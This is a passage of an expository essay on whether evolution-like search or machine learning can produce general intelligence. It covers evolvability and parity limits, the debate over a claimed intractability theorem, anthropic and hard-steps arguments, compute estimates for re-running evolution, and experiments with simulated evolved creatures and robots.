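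Valiant proved that rules of the form "act only if all of these conditions hold" are evolvable, provided that every combination of conditions is equally common. Suppose the best rule is to act when it is warm, wet and light. An organism that always acts is right in 12.5% of situations. One that checks only for warmth is right in 62.5%, and one that checks for warmth and wetness in 87.5%. Mutations can add one condition at a time, and each of these additions immediately makes the organism right more often.

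In *Distribution-Independent Evolvability of Linear Threshold Functions* (2011), Vitaly Feldman proved that these rules are not evolvable if the situations may occur with any frequencies, rather than equally often. They become evolvable again under a different scoring scheme, in which organisms can give graded responses and large errors lower the score disproportionately more than small ones.

### Learning from averages

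The survival of organisms in Valiant's model depends only on their average performance, and they get no feedback on individual responses. This links evolution to the statistical query, an older idea in learning theory.

A learner that uses statistical queries can request the fraction of examples that have some property, but not the examples themselves. The answer is correct to within a stated error. *Evolution and Computational Learning Theory* (2013) compares the source of these answers to a middleman between the learner and the data. In a more restricted version, the learner proposes a function and receives only its correlation with the target.

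A mutant's performance is such a correlation, so anything that can evolve in Valiant's sense can also be learned from correlational queries. Feldman proved the converse in 2008, and *Robust Learning under Strong Noise via SQs* (2020) states both results. Feldman's construction turns a learner into an evolutionary algorithm. The genome stores the answers to the learner's queries so far, mutation adds a candidate answer to the next query, and selection keeps the genomes whose candidate answers are correct.

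The equivalence lets researchers apply existing theorems about learning to evolution. The theory allows any efficient program, however sophisticated, to generate mutations, whereas real mutations are copying errors. A proof that something can evolve in this theory may therefore be weak evidence that it can evolve in nature, but a proof that something can't evolve is stronger because it rules out every efficient mutation procedure.

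### The unknown subset of 50 bits

Parity is the standard example of a function that can't evolve. Given a string of 50 bits, the function returns whether the bits in a secretly chosen subset of positions have an odd or even sum. There are 2^50 possible subsets, or about 1.1 × 10^15.

Suppose each candidate in an evolutionary algorithm is a guess at the hidden subset, scored by how often it gives the correct answer on random strings. A guess that includes 49 of the 50 hidden positions and no others fails whenever the missing bit is 1, which is half the time. In general, a wrong guess fails exactly when the positions that belong to either the guess or the true subset, but not both, contain an odd number of 1s. For random bits, the chance of that is one half. Every wrong guess therefore scores 50% on average, so selection cannot favor the ones that are closer to the true subset.

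A cleverer encoding doesn't reduce the number of trials. The squares of the correlations between any function a genome might encode and all the parities add up to at most 1, so the function can have a correlation of 0.001 or more with at most a million of them. Covering all 10^15 parities would take about a billion different candidates, and measuring a correlation that small takes about a million trials per candidate, so the total is again about 10^15. The computer scientist Michael Kearns, who introduced statistical queries in the 1990s, used parity to show that they can't efficiently solve some otherwise easy problems.

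The problem is indeed easy for anyone who can look at the examples one by one. Let *s*₁ be 1 if the first position belongs to the subset and 0 if it doesn't, and so on. Each example is then an equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. With three positions, the examples might be:

- 110 is odd, so *s*₁ + *s*₂ = 1.
- 011 is odd, so *s*₂ + *s*₃ = 1.
- 111 is even, so *s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃ = 0.

Adding the first and third equations leaves *s*₃ = 1. The second then gives *s*₂ = 0 and the first gives *s*₁ = 1, so the subset consists of the first and third positions. This method is Gaussian elimination, which schools teach for ordinary simultaneous equations. With 50 positions, it takes an average of 51.6 random examples to get enough equations, and a computer can solve them in a fraction of a second.

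Elimination needs error-free examples, because it adds equations together and one wrong answer makes the equations derived from it unreliable. If even a modest fraction of the answers are wrong, the problem becomes so hard that cryptographers have based codes on it.

So elimination quickly finds a subset that selection can't find with reasonable resources. The limit applies to a way of searching, not to computation in general. Evolution can still overcome it indirectly. Without finding the subset itself, natural selection produced people, who invented elimination and can use it on any subset. An evolved learner can examine individual examples during its lifetime, even though selection only averages over the results.

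Nobody has shown that abstract concepts resemble parities, either. Parity is an extreme case because knowing all but one of the parts is no help at all. If having most of a new concept were equally useless, much of the critics' case would follow, but parity provides no evidence that it is.

### What gradient descent can and can't learn

Gradient descent can face the same limit, even though it gets a separate slope for each weight. If it computes each slope over a very large number of examples, the slope is an average too. With squared error, the only part of the slope that depends on the target is a correlation between the target and some other function.

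Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah worked out the consequence for parities in 2017. The variance of the slopes across the possible targets is at most their typical squared size divided by the number of targets. For 50 bits, the slopes differ from one hidden subset to another by about 3 parts in 100 million, so training adjusts the network in nearly the same way whichever subset is correct. That difference is smaller than the rounding error in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and far smaller than the random variation from using a sample of a million examples.

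The result assumes that the initial weights contain no information about the subset, that there are far fewer training steps than subsets, and that the slopes are averages or contain some noise. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon showed in 2020 that the last assumption is essential. If training uses one example at a time and the arithmetic is precise enough, gradient descent on a specially designed network can imitate any efficient learning algorithm, including elimination. This network uses its weights as a computer's memory, so nobody would expect an ordinary network to learn this way, but their result rules out a general theorem that gradient descent can't learn parities.

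Ordinary networks can learn parities if the subset is small. With three relevant bits out of 50, there are only 19,600 possible subsets. Boaz Barak and colleagues trained standard networks on such problems in 2022. The error stayed flat for a long time and then fell suddenly, although the weights had been moving gradually towards the solution all along. Training time grows steeply with the size of the subset.

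Partial credit also helps here. Noam Wies, Yoav Levine and Amnon Shashua proved in 2022 that a network can efficiently learn large parities if its training examples also show intermediate results, so that each step combines only two values. But whoever writes out those results must already know which bits matter.

A language model can avoid the difficulty as people do, by writing a Gaussian elimination program and running it on 60 examples. The theorem limits how training can put this particular subset into the weights, but not what a trained model can do with a general method it learned from text. The dispute over intelligence is mostly about such methods.

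### The Ingenia theorem

Parity is an artificial target, and a theorem about human behaviour would matter much more. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) say they have one. They conclude that nobody can build a human-like mind by machine learning in any realistic amount of time. They grant that thinking is a form of computation, so they don't claim that machines can't think in principle.

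They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data: error-free pairs of situations and human behaviours, as many as she likes. She may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her task is only to find a program, no longer than some limit, that picks a human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance would, and she needs only a modest probability of finding one. If *B* is the set of all behaviours and *B*ₛ the set of those that a human might show in situation *s*, the program *A* must satisfy

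Pr[*A*(*s*) is in *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + *ε*(*n*),

where *n* is the length of the description of a situation and *ε*(*n*) is a margin that shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*.

The proof reduces another problem to hers. In that problem, which they call Perfect-vs-Chance, someone receives samples of strings with a label of 0 or 1 and a promise that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program predicts every label, or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin. The task is to work out which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara's work from 2022 implies that no fast method can do this in general, given standard assumptions about complexity that nearly everyone in the field believes but nobody has proved. The argument then goes:

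1. Suppose Dr. Ingenia has a fast learning method.
2. Give it the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, with the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours".
3. Run it several times, test each resulting program on fresh samples and keep the best.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, answer that none does.
5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so Dr. Ingenia has no such method.

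Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that current AI systems are "decoys" that must differ from people in a vast number of situations, however impressive they look. They think that if an AI seems human-like, nobody has tested it hard enough.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) finds the mistake in step 2. Dr. Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour, but the proof applies it to samples from an arbitrary source. A method could learn well from human behaviour and still fail on those samples. The proof establishes only that no fast method learns every learnable-looking pattern, which theorists have known since the 1980s.

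To show that the proof must be flawed, Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", an image collection. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would imply that learning to label ImageNet is intractable too, yet neural networks learned to do it in 2012. It would also imply that learning to tell images brighter than average grey from darker ones is intractable, although that task is trivial.

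The only restriction Van Rooij and colleagues place on the source of the data is that a reasonably fast program must be able to generate the samples. Guerzhoy replies that this restriction is far too weak. It allows cryptographic scrambling functions, which are fast to compute but practically impossible to learn from examples, and nobody has shown that human behaviour contains anything like them.

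One could try to repair the proof by arguing that some human behaviour must be unlearnable because people can carry out algorithms, including scrambling functions. Guerzhoy answers that people do such work with pen and paper, and that their written steps would make the behaviour much easier to learn. If the data left out those steps, or a secret key the person was using, no one could predict the output, but this would show only that predictions fail when somebody hides the relevant information.

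I find this reply convincing because a theorem about the hardest possible data doesn't limit what can be learned from data as structured as human behaviour. The reply doesn't prove that human behaviour is learnable, and Guerzhoy says so.

Two further weaknesses would remain even if someone repaired the proof. First, intractability describes how the computational resources needed grow as situations get more complex without limit, but it doesn't give the size at which the task becomes infeasible. Van Rooij and colleagues allow that trivially simple situations may be manageable and assert that those of human complexity are not, but the theorem doesn't establish that boundary. Second, the proof concerns imitating human behavior. A system could learn and solve a wide range of unfamiliar problems without behaving as people do, so a proof that imitation is intractable would not rule out other forms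 of general intelligence.

Guerzhoy's reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) added an argument from natural history. The Earth is a physical system that produced beings who use language. If producing such beings were computationally intractable, then either something extremely improbable happened on Earth, or complexity theory's standard assumption that P ≠ NP (that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve) is false.

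This argument is weaker than the objection about the data. Dr. Ingenia has to match a pattern of behaviour fixed beforehand, but evolution never did. It could produce whatever thinkers it happened to reach, which may be much easier. The argument therefore counts against the claim that producing thinkers in general is intractable, but hardly at all against the claim that copying a particular kind is.

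*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) supports Guerzhoy's demand for a precise description of the data. It defines general intelligence relative to a family of tasks, how often each task occurs, a measure of performance and a budget of resources. On this definition, no system is generally intelligent regardless of how often each task occurs, and in some cases a tiny change in those frequencies is enough to make a system no longer generally intelligent. Like the no-free-lunch theorems, this result weakens confident claims on both sides. Anyone who claims that a machine has general intelligence also has to specify the tasks.

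### Chaitin's evolving programs

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin tried to prove a positive result about evolution. In a model he developed around 2010, an organism is a computer program that prints one whole number and stops, and its fitness is that number. Fitness therefore has no upper limit, and naming very large numbers takes mathematical ingenuity, because one has to move from addition to multiplication, then to powers and beyond.

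A mutation is also a program, chosen at random, that takes the current organism as input and produces a new one. A mutation *K* bits long has a probability of about 2^−*K*, so simple changes are common, but a single mutation can rewrite the whole organism. If the new organism prints a larger number, it replaces the old one.

Chaitin asked how many mutations it takes to reach the largest number that any program of up to *N* bits can print. The figures for *N* = 100 ignore constant factors:

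| Method | Growth | *N* = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search, with no memory of earlier successes | 2^*N* | about 10^30 |
| Random mutation with selection | between *N*² and *N*³ | 10,000 to 1,000,000 |
| The best mutations, chosen in the best order | *N* | 100 |

Random evolution is thus slower than an ideal designer, but not by much, and it is enormously faster than exhaustive search.

The proof uses a number called Ω, the probability that a randomly chosen program eventually stops. An organism containing a guess at Ω runs all possible programs side by side until those that have stopped account for that much probability, then prints a number larger than any they printed. The organism eventually stops if the guess is below Ω and runs forever if it is above. Among guesses below Ω, closer ones give bigger numbers. The mutations "add 1/2 to the guess", "add 1/4", "add 1/8" and so on, each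 kept only if the organism still stops, build up Ω one binary digit at a time. The mutation for the *k*th digit is short to describe and turns up about once in every *k* tries, or somewhat less often, so the waiting times for the first *N* digits add up to a little more than *N*².

Checking whether an organism still stops means solving Turing's halting problem, so Chaitin's model assumes an oracle, an imaginary device that always gives the right answer. No physical process could supply one. The model also counts only mutations, not running time. The organisms' running times grow faster than any formula a computer could evaluate, so even the successful ones would soon take longer than the age of the universe to print their numbers.

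Besides saving time, the oracle reveals whether the next digit of Ω is a 1 by reporting whether each guess is too high, much as the scorer in the guessing game reveals the hidden string. Chaitin's comparison is fair because exhaustive search gets the same help. But the result confirms only that partial credit still helps when the target has no upper limit. It doesn't show that a real search could get the information it would need.

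Some researchers have used the idea without the oracle. Santiago Hernández-Orozco, Narsis Kiani and Hector Zenil reported in 2018 that, on small binary patterns, evolution usually reached structured targets faster when simple mutations were more likely than complicated ones. This preference for simple mutations is another inductive bias, and it helps only when the targets are also simple.

### Limits on perfect solutions and perfect tests

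Prok (2016), in *Life, The Mind, and Everything*, argues against evolution on the grounds that undecidability prevents it from finding optimal solutions. That is true in Chaitin's model without the oracle, since no program can find the champion for every length. But optimality matters little to an organism, which only has to do better than its competitors, or to an engineer, who usually wants something good enough.

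Majumdar applies similar reasoning to tests of intelligence. Turing showed that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it stops. Henry Rice proved the same for nearly any other property of what programs compute. General intelligence, as Majumdar defines it, is such a property, so no automatic procedure can certify all and only the generally intelligent systems, and no system can reliably certify itself.

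This is a stronger version of Deutsch's premise about the Turing test, since it rules out a perfect automatic judge even if the judge is intelligent. It doesn't prevent a search from succeeding, because an imperfect judge can still rank candidates, as with the halting predictors. A developer can also test a system on thousands of tasks without proving anything about the rest.

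## What the evolution of animals and humans shows

Variation and selection produced thinkers on Earth, so no sound theorem can show that they never do. Over billions of years, copying errors and unequal survival led to animals that do algebra and study dark matter. Deutsch accepts this and disputes only what it means for engineers.

The roboticist Hans Moravec compared building intelligent machines to building aeroplanes. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people built aircraft. The philosopher David Chalmers developed this idea into an argument that since evolution produced human intelligence without miracles, people probably can too, before long.

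Evolution produced humans who learn abstract concepts from experience and from other people. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a study of how much computing advanced AI might need, puts the information in the human genome at about 750 megabytes, or 6 billion bits. The brain has at least 100 trillion connections, or about 17,000 for every bit, so the genome can't specify each connection, and it certainly doesn't contain the concept of entropy. Humans therefore show that selection, learning and culture can together produce abstract concepts, but they are no evidence that selection alone would.

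Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, describe two ways to argue that people could engineer intelligence because it evolved. The first is indirect and holds that if a blind process solved the problem, it can't be all that hard, so clever people will solve it somehow. The second is that people could run an evolutionary algorithm on computers fast enough to match what natural selection did. Both arguments assume that intelligence was not extraordinarily hard to evolve, and the fact that it evolved on Earth can't by itself establish that.

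### Why every observer finds a success

We can't estimate how likely intelligence is to evolve from the fact that it evolved on Earth, because anyone asking the question must live on a planet where it did. A smooth path of small improvements might lead from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, so that most planets with life produce intelligent beings. Or workable designs might be so rare that only one planet with life in 10^1000 does. In either case, the inhabitants of a successful planet would look into their past and find that intelligence had evolved there.

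The physicist Brandon Carter made this argument in 1983. In terms of probability,

odds of "easy" against "hard" after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if easy) / P(evidence if hard).

Anyone able to ask whether life or intelligence exists here will find that it does. Carter therefore assigns this evidence a probability of 1 both if life or intelligence is likely to arise and if it is unlikely to, so the evidence doesn't change the odds between the two hypotheses.

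*The Abiogenesis Timescale* (Whitmire, 2025) disputes this for the origin of life. Whitmire thinks the probabilities should describe the situation before life began, when nothing distinguished Earth from other planets of its type. Life on Earth would then count as evidence that life is not astronomically rare. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) agrees with Whitmire but warns that a single case supports only limited conclusions. The warning applies when comparing similar probabilities. On Whitmire's view, one success favours odds of one in two over one in ten by only a factor of five, though it would all but rule out one in 10^1000. But his proposal treats Earth as if it had been picked at random from lifeless planets and then observed, when the people weighing the evidence could only have appeared on a planet where life began.

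Philosophers have two rival rules for such cases, which Shulman and Bostrom illustrate with a coin toss. God creates ten people in numbered rooms if the coin lands heads, and a thousand if it lands tails. You then learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of whatever group exists. You start at even odds, and your low room number then shifts them to 100 to 1 for heads. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more people in them. You therefore start at 100 to 1 for tails, and your room number shifts the odds back to even.

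The self-indication assumption favours the view that intelligence evolves easily by a factor of 10^1000, because there would be that many times more planets with people like us if the view were true. No fossil evidence could outweigh such a factor, which is a good reason to distrust the assumption. It would also make people certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like them, as long as they initially gave the idea any chance. Under the self-sampling assumption, the fact that we evolved does not by itself settle how easily intelligence evolves.

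One case shows that something can happen, but gives almost no information about how often it does. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) cites a calculation by Spiegel and Turner that reached a similar result for the origin of life. The single example fits both the view that life is nearly certain to arise and the view that it is extremely rare, and the answer depends mostly on the starting assumptions.

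### Intelligence that evolved more than once

Observers are bound to find that intelligence evolved in their own ancestry. This selection effect can't explain away the evidence from other intelligent animals, because observers aren't guaranteed to find intelligence outside their own lineage. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses also evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. The ancestors of crows and humans diverged about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

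Shulman and Bostrom conclude that evolving complex learning and tool use from simple nervous systems was probably not extremely hard, but they have several reservations. The animals with these abilities all inherited a nervous system from a common ancestor, so the very unlikely step may have come before their lineages split. Eyes, for example, evolved separately in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had. A crow's brain may also work in a way that doesn't extend to human thought, just as a chess program's methods don't extend to conversation.

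No other lineage has reached the human level of intelligence. This is weaker evidence that the level is hard to reach than it seems, because the first species to reach it takes over the niche and may wipe out its rivals, as humans did. But it still leaves a gap in the evidence for abilities between those of crows and humans, which include most of what critics mean by abstract concepts.

### The hard-steps model

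The Earth's age is about half the Sun's total lifespan, so intelligence took roughly as long to appear as a star like ours lasts. This match is surprising because biology and stellar physics have no obvious connection. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. Carter also concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than any planet has, and that the rare successes come late in the available time. In this model, human evolution depended on a few "hard steps", each with an expected wait longer than the time available.

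The economist Robin Hanson used lock-picking to explain the odd statistics of such steps. In his example, people try to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear only about those who finish within an hour. Their times on the easy locks reflect how easy those locks are. But a lock that takes ten hours on average and one that takes a million years both appear to take about a quarter of an hour, because we never hear about the slower attempts.

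In this model, the chance of completing *n* hard steps by time *t* grows as *t*^*n*. Among planets that succeed within a habitable period *T*, the share that have succeeded by time *t* is therefore

(*t*/*T*)^*n*.

Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion. If evolving intelligence takes seven hard steps, it would appear as early as it did on Earth on about 21% of the planets where it evolves at all. If it takes a hundred, that share falls to about 3 in 10 billion. Shulman and Bostrom infer that luck may explain a handful of steps but can't have sped up the whole course of evolution. They also infer that at most one hard step is likely to have occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. But the model limits only the number of hard steps, not their difficulty, so the step from apes to humans could still have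 been extremely unlikely.

In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) question whether there were any hard steps. The five most popular candidates are the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, multicellular animals and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened only once, and they are on average 0.84 billion years apart, roughly the even spacing Carter's model predicts.

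Another explanation for the long wait, from Mills and colleagues, is that the early Earth may have been uninhabitable for humans and some of their forerunners. Each stage would then have been possible only once the global environment allowed it. In Live Science's *'Perhaps it's only a matter of time'*, Mills says humans evolved "on time". A step that looks unique need not have been improbable either, since other lineages may have taken it and died out.

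They don't claim to have refuted Carter, but if they are right, much of the delay came from conditions on the planet's surface, which a computer doesn't have to reproduce. That would remove an argument that intelligence is improbable, but it wouldn't show how probable intelligence was once conditions were suitable.

### The cost of repeating evolution by computer

Even if evolution was not especially lucky, copying it may cost too much. Cotra estimated how much computation animal brains have performed since the first neurons appeared, about 600 million years ago. Nematodes, a group of tiny worms, dominate the estimate because there are so many of them. About 10^21 worms at 10,000 operations per second make 10^25, against 7 × 10^24 for 7 billion people. Treating the worm as the average animal gives

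10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 operations per second = 10^41 operations.

The language model Grok 4 had the largest training run known to the research institute Epoch AI in September 2026, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Evolution's total is 200 trillion times larger. By Cotra's figures, the run used about as many operations as all animal brains together perform in 50 seconds. Training runs for leading language models have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate they would reach evolution's total in another 20 years, if chips, power and budgets grew to match. Companies may have done larger runs without disclosing them, but even a run a hundred times the size would be about 2 trillion times smaller than evolution's total.

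Shulman and Bostrom's earlier calculation started from insects and estimated a requirement of 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second for a year, or about 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 operations in total. The range is huge partly because nobody knows how closely a simulation has to follow a real neuron, and the most detailed models need millions of times as much computation as simple ones.

These figures cover only brains. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, objects that an engineer would have to simulate the animals' surroundings too. If each worm's surroundings took a billion operations per second, the total would rise to 10^46. One reply in the forum discussion of Sempere's piece is that the creatures might need only fairly simple games, played for an enormously long time. Shulman and Bostrom also expect a world designed to reward reasoning to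 work better than a faithful copy of nature. Nobody has yet found a simple world known to be enough. Robots would not need simulated physics, but they would have to run in real time, and repeating the important developments might take them millions of years.

The computation needed to evolve intelligence also depends on luck. Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP covers one attempt, on a planet where it succeeded. If only one similar planet in a million produced intelligence, the expected computation would be 10^47 FLOP.

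Engineers can also avoid much of the computation that natural evolution required. They don't have to evolve a metabolism, because computers run on electricity, but this doesn't reduce Cotra's figure of 10^41 operations, which covers only nervous systems. But engineers can also avoid inefficiencies in how natural selection produced intelligence. Selection didn't specifically favor intelligence and often worked against it, since large brains use a lot of energy and take a long time to mature. Survival is a noisy test of ability. Populations are as large as the food supply allows, which may be far larger than an efficient search needs, and they keep producing the same lethal mutations. Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding such waste might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. A reduction of 25 orders of magnitude would lower Cotra's figure to 10^16 operations, which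 a laptop could do in an afternoon. The estimate is therefore too uncertain to show whether artificial evolution is computationally feasible.

Experience with other methods suggests that AI could need much less computation than evolution used. Cotra's example is AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game *StarCraft II* and took about 10^23 operations to train. If training were only as efficient as natural selection, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons. Cotra gave only a 10% chance that advanced AI would need more computation than her evolution-based estimate, and she expected it to need much less. Even so, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that her central forecast, the 2050s, now looks too late. But the reductions so far have come largely from gradient descent and, in language models, from human writing, so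 they are weak evidence about how little computation an evolutionary algorithm would need without either.

### Did evolution do the hard part first?

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, instead inferred from evolution's timetable that moving and sensing are the hard part of intelligence, and that language and reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can do both. *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) points out that life took about 3 billion years to get from single cells to fish and insects, whereas humans have existed for a few million years and writing for about 5,000. Brooks therefore built robots with no internal model of the world. He made them from small circuits that connected a few sensor signals to an action, and added new layers of behaviour on top of old ones.

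David Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, agreed that a surprising amount of behaviour needs no concepts. Someone doing a jigsaw can try a piece and see whether it fits, and a correct move never causes trouble later. But someone making tea for guests needs to know how many there are to decide how much water and how many cups to use, and can't tell that by looking at the kettle.

Kirsh argued that concepts must transfer to new cases and combine with one another, including in thoughts about what might happen. A robot that finds drink cans by looking for a streak of red has learned nothing it can use to find a coffee cup. Its designer can add another layer for cups, and another for the next object, but the robot still won't recognize what the objects have in common. Kirsh expected similar problems when a robot had to predict what others would do, take advice, weigh several goals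 against each other, or work out why its usual method had failed.

He also explained the timetable in another way. Language lets people draw attention to an abstract feature, such as the bluntness of a pin, and culture passes on what they learn much faster than genes can. Human reasoning may have developed quickly for that reason, even if the step that made it possible was very hard. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) treats both symbolic language and the genetic code as bottlenecks. The lock example shows another weakness in Brooks's inference. If a step was hard, the time it took doesn't indicate how hard it was.

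Later AI supports Brooks's view that perception and movement are harder for machines than they look. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, when robots still had trouble crossing a cluttered room, and language models were writing competent essays and programs well before anyone could trust a robot to tidy an unfamiliar kitchen. But Brooks also expected reasoning to be built on top of movement, and language models learned to reason without first learning to move.

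Kirsh's doubts about scaling have held up better. Brooks went on to co-found iRobot, whose Roomba vacuum cleaner brought simple layered behaviours into millions of homes. It cleaned floors well enough, but the approach did not lead to a general household robot. Later Roombas also build a map of the house, the kind of internal model Brooks had hoped to avoid.

The order in which machines acquired these abilities also reflects the data available to them. The internet holds an enormous amount of text but very few records of how hard to grip a cup. That text contains the language and accumulated culture that Kirsh credited with humans' rapid rise. We can therefore infer little from language models about how long a population of wandering robots would take to invent language.

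## Simulated evolution of bodies and behaviour

Nobody has let a population of robots evolve for long enough to see whether it would develop general intelligence. But since the early 1990s researchers have evolved simpler creatures, mostly in simulation, where a lifetime takes seconds and no hardware breaks. These experiments are the most direct evidence of what bodies and behaviour selection can produce, and of how much the experimenters had to supply themselves.

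### Karl Sims's creatures

Karl Sims evolved the best-known simulated creatures in 1994 at Thinking Machines, a supercomputer company. Others had evolved controllers for bodies that a person had designed, but Sims evolved bodies and controllers together, starting from random designs.

Each creature's genotype, the encoded description that mutation and crossover act on, was a graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows. A node described one rigid block, including its size and the type of joint that attached it to the previous block. An arrow gave the position, angle and scale at which to attach the next block. The program built the body by following the arrows from a starting node. An arrow that looped back to its own node produced a chain of similar blocks, such as a tail. Two arrows to the same node could produce a pair of matching legs, so a single mutation to that node could change both legs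 at once.

Each node also contained a smaller graph, which described the circuit for that block. The inputs came from sensors for joint angle, touch and light, and the outputs were forces at the joint. Units between the inputs and outputs each did one simple operation, such as adding, comparing or producing a regular wave. When the program copied a leg, it copied the circuit too.

The population was typically 300. Each creature spent about ten seconds in a simulated world and received a score:

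- **Swimming:** speed away from the starting point, with extra weight on the end of the test so that a single push at the start wasn't enough.
- **Walking:** horizontal speed. The program first let the body collapse under gravity, so that a creature couldn't score by toppling over.
- **Jumping:** the height of the creature's lowest part.
- **Following:** average speed towards a light, over several trials with the light in different places.

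The top fifth of each generation survived and bred. After 50 to 100 generations, Sims had evolved water snakes, paddlers with flippers, inchworms, hoppers, and creatures that rocked themselves along by wagging a limb in the air. Separate runs often produced completely different solutions. The runs were tiny by today's standards: 100 generations of 300 creatures, at ten seconds each, come to about 83 hours of simulated time.

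In a second set of experiments, pairs of creatures competed for a cube. If *d*₁ and *d*₂ are their final distances from it, the first creature's score was

1 + (*d*₂ − *d*₁)/(*d*₁ + *d*₂),

so it paid to keep the opponent away as well as to get close. Some creatures covered the cube with their bodies. Others batted it aside with one arm and caught it with the other. In some runs the lead changed hands many times, as each species evolved a counter to the other's latest strategy.

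Most of these creatures did the same thing whatever their opponent did. Sims suspected that a species could adapt over generations more easily than it could evolve individuals that adapted during a contest. General intelligence requires the second kind of adaptation. Sims suggested using many more species, so that no fixed routine could beat them all.

### Robots that steer by sight

The Sussex group wanted robots that responded to what they saw. In *Explorations in Evolutionary Robotics*, Cliff, Harvey and Husbands (1993) began with a simulated robot in a round room with black walls and a white floor and ceiling. It had two light sensors and was scored on how much time it spent near the centre. The scoring formula did not include light, yet the best robots used their light sensors to reach the centre and stay there. The experimenters had supplied the sensors, the motors and a room where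 brightness gave a clue to position, but the steering method evolved.

Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1994), in *Seeing the Light*, then evolved controllers on the real robot that hung from an overhead frame. Testing each generation of only 30 controllers took an hour and a half. The robot's first task was to approach a wide sheet of white paper on one wall. Two runs from random populations made little progress in 15 generations. The researchers then watched a random population, picked one controller whose movements looked vaguely interesting, and started again with 30 copies of it. Good performers appeared in under ten generations.

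The next task, approaching a narrow strip of paper, took six more generations. The best robot could also follow a moving cylinder, which nobody had selected for. In the last task, two paper shapes hung on the wall, and the robot had to approach the triangle and avoid the rectangle. Several robots could do this after about 15 more generations.

The winning controller used two small patches of the camera image. The robot drove straight ahead when the first patch was dark and the second was bright, and otherwise it turned. Husbands and colleagues explain that the patches were placed so that the robot fixed on the triangle's sloping edge. As it approached the rectangle, both patches became bright and it turned away. This simple solution doesn't involve a concept of a triangle, because the robot has no representation of three sides that it could combine with anything else.

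The other controllers depended even more on their surroundings. Some chased spots of light reflected on the walls. Controllers that worked by day failed under artificial light at night, and vice versa. A software error had also switched off the touch sensors and made one of them produce random noise, which the best tracker's circuit used.

### Ten behaviours and a syllabus

In *Open-Ended Behavioral Complexity for Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Lessin, Fussell and Miikkulainen (2013) measured complexity by the number of distinguishable behaviours in a creature's repertoire. Sims's light-followers had perhaps four. Nineteen years later, evolved creatures looked better, but none clearly had more behaviours.

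Lessin and colleagues wrote a syllabus of ten tasks for a simulated creature. The creature first evolved to move forwards, turn left and turn right. It then combined the two turns to face a light, and combined facing the light with moving forwards to reach it. Next it evolved to strike, to attack by reaching the light and then striking, to turn away, to retreat, and finally to choose between attack and retreat. After each task, the program locked the evolved circuit and added a single control that turned the whole skill up or down. A later skill could then use an earlier one as if it were a muscle. If two skills conflicted, such as turning left and turning right, only the more active one took effect.

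In the final task the creature met either a single disc, which it should attack, or a spinning stack of three discs, which would destroy it on contact. With simpler scoring, creatures evolved that reacted in the same way to both. The researchers therefore tested each creature on both targets from *n* directions and used the formula

score = (*B* + 2*n* × *W*)/(2*n* + 1),

where *B* is the average of the better result in each direction and *W* is the average of the worse. A creature that always attacks does well on *B* and badly on *W*, so nearly all the credit depends on telling the targets apart. The small contribution from *B* still rewards a beginner that can handle only one of them.

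The result was about double the previous record, by the researchers' count. They supplied the ten goals, their order, the list of conflicts and the scoring rules, and could choose by hand among the high scorers at each stage. The evolutionary algorithm produced the body, the positions of the muscles and eyes, and the circuits, which would have been impractical to design by hand. Deutsch's suspicion that the programmer supplies the important knowledge fits the researchers' plan well but not the evolved movements.

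Stanton (2017), in *Simultaneous incremental neuroevolution of motor control, navigation and object manipulation*, looked more closely at how to order training tasks. A four-legged creature with a fixed body had to climb over obstacles of any height up to 10 centimetres, half the length of its torso. Each generation of 50 creatures faced only one height, and each run lasted 5,000 generations. Neither using the tallest obstacle throughout nor raising the height steadily produced a creature that could manage every height, in 100 runs of each. Raising the height steadily risks losing earlier abilities, because selection no longer depends on them.

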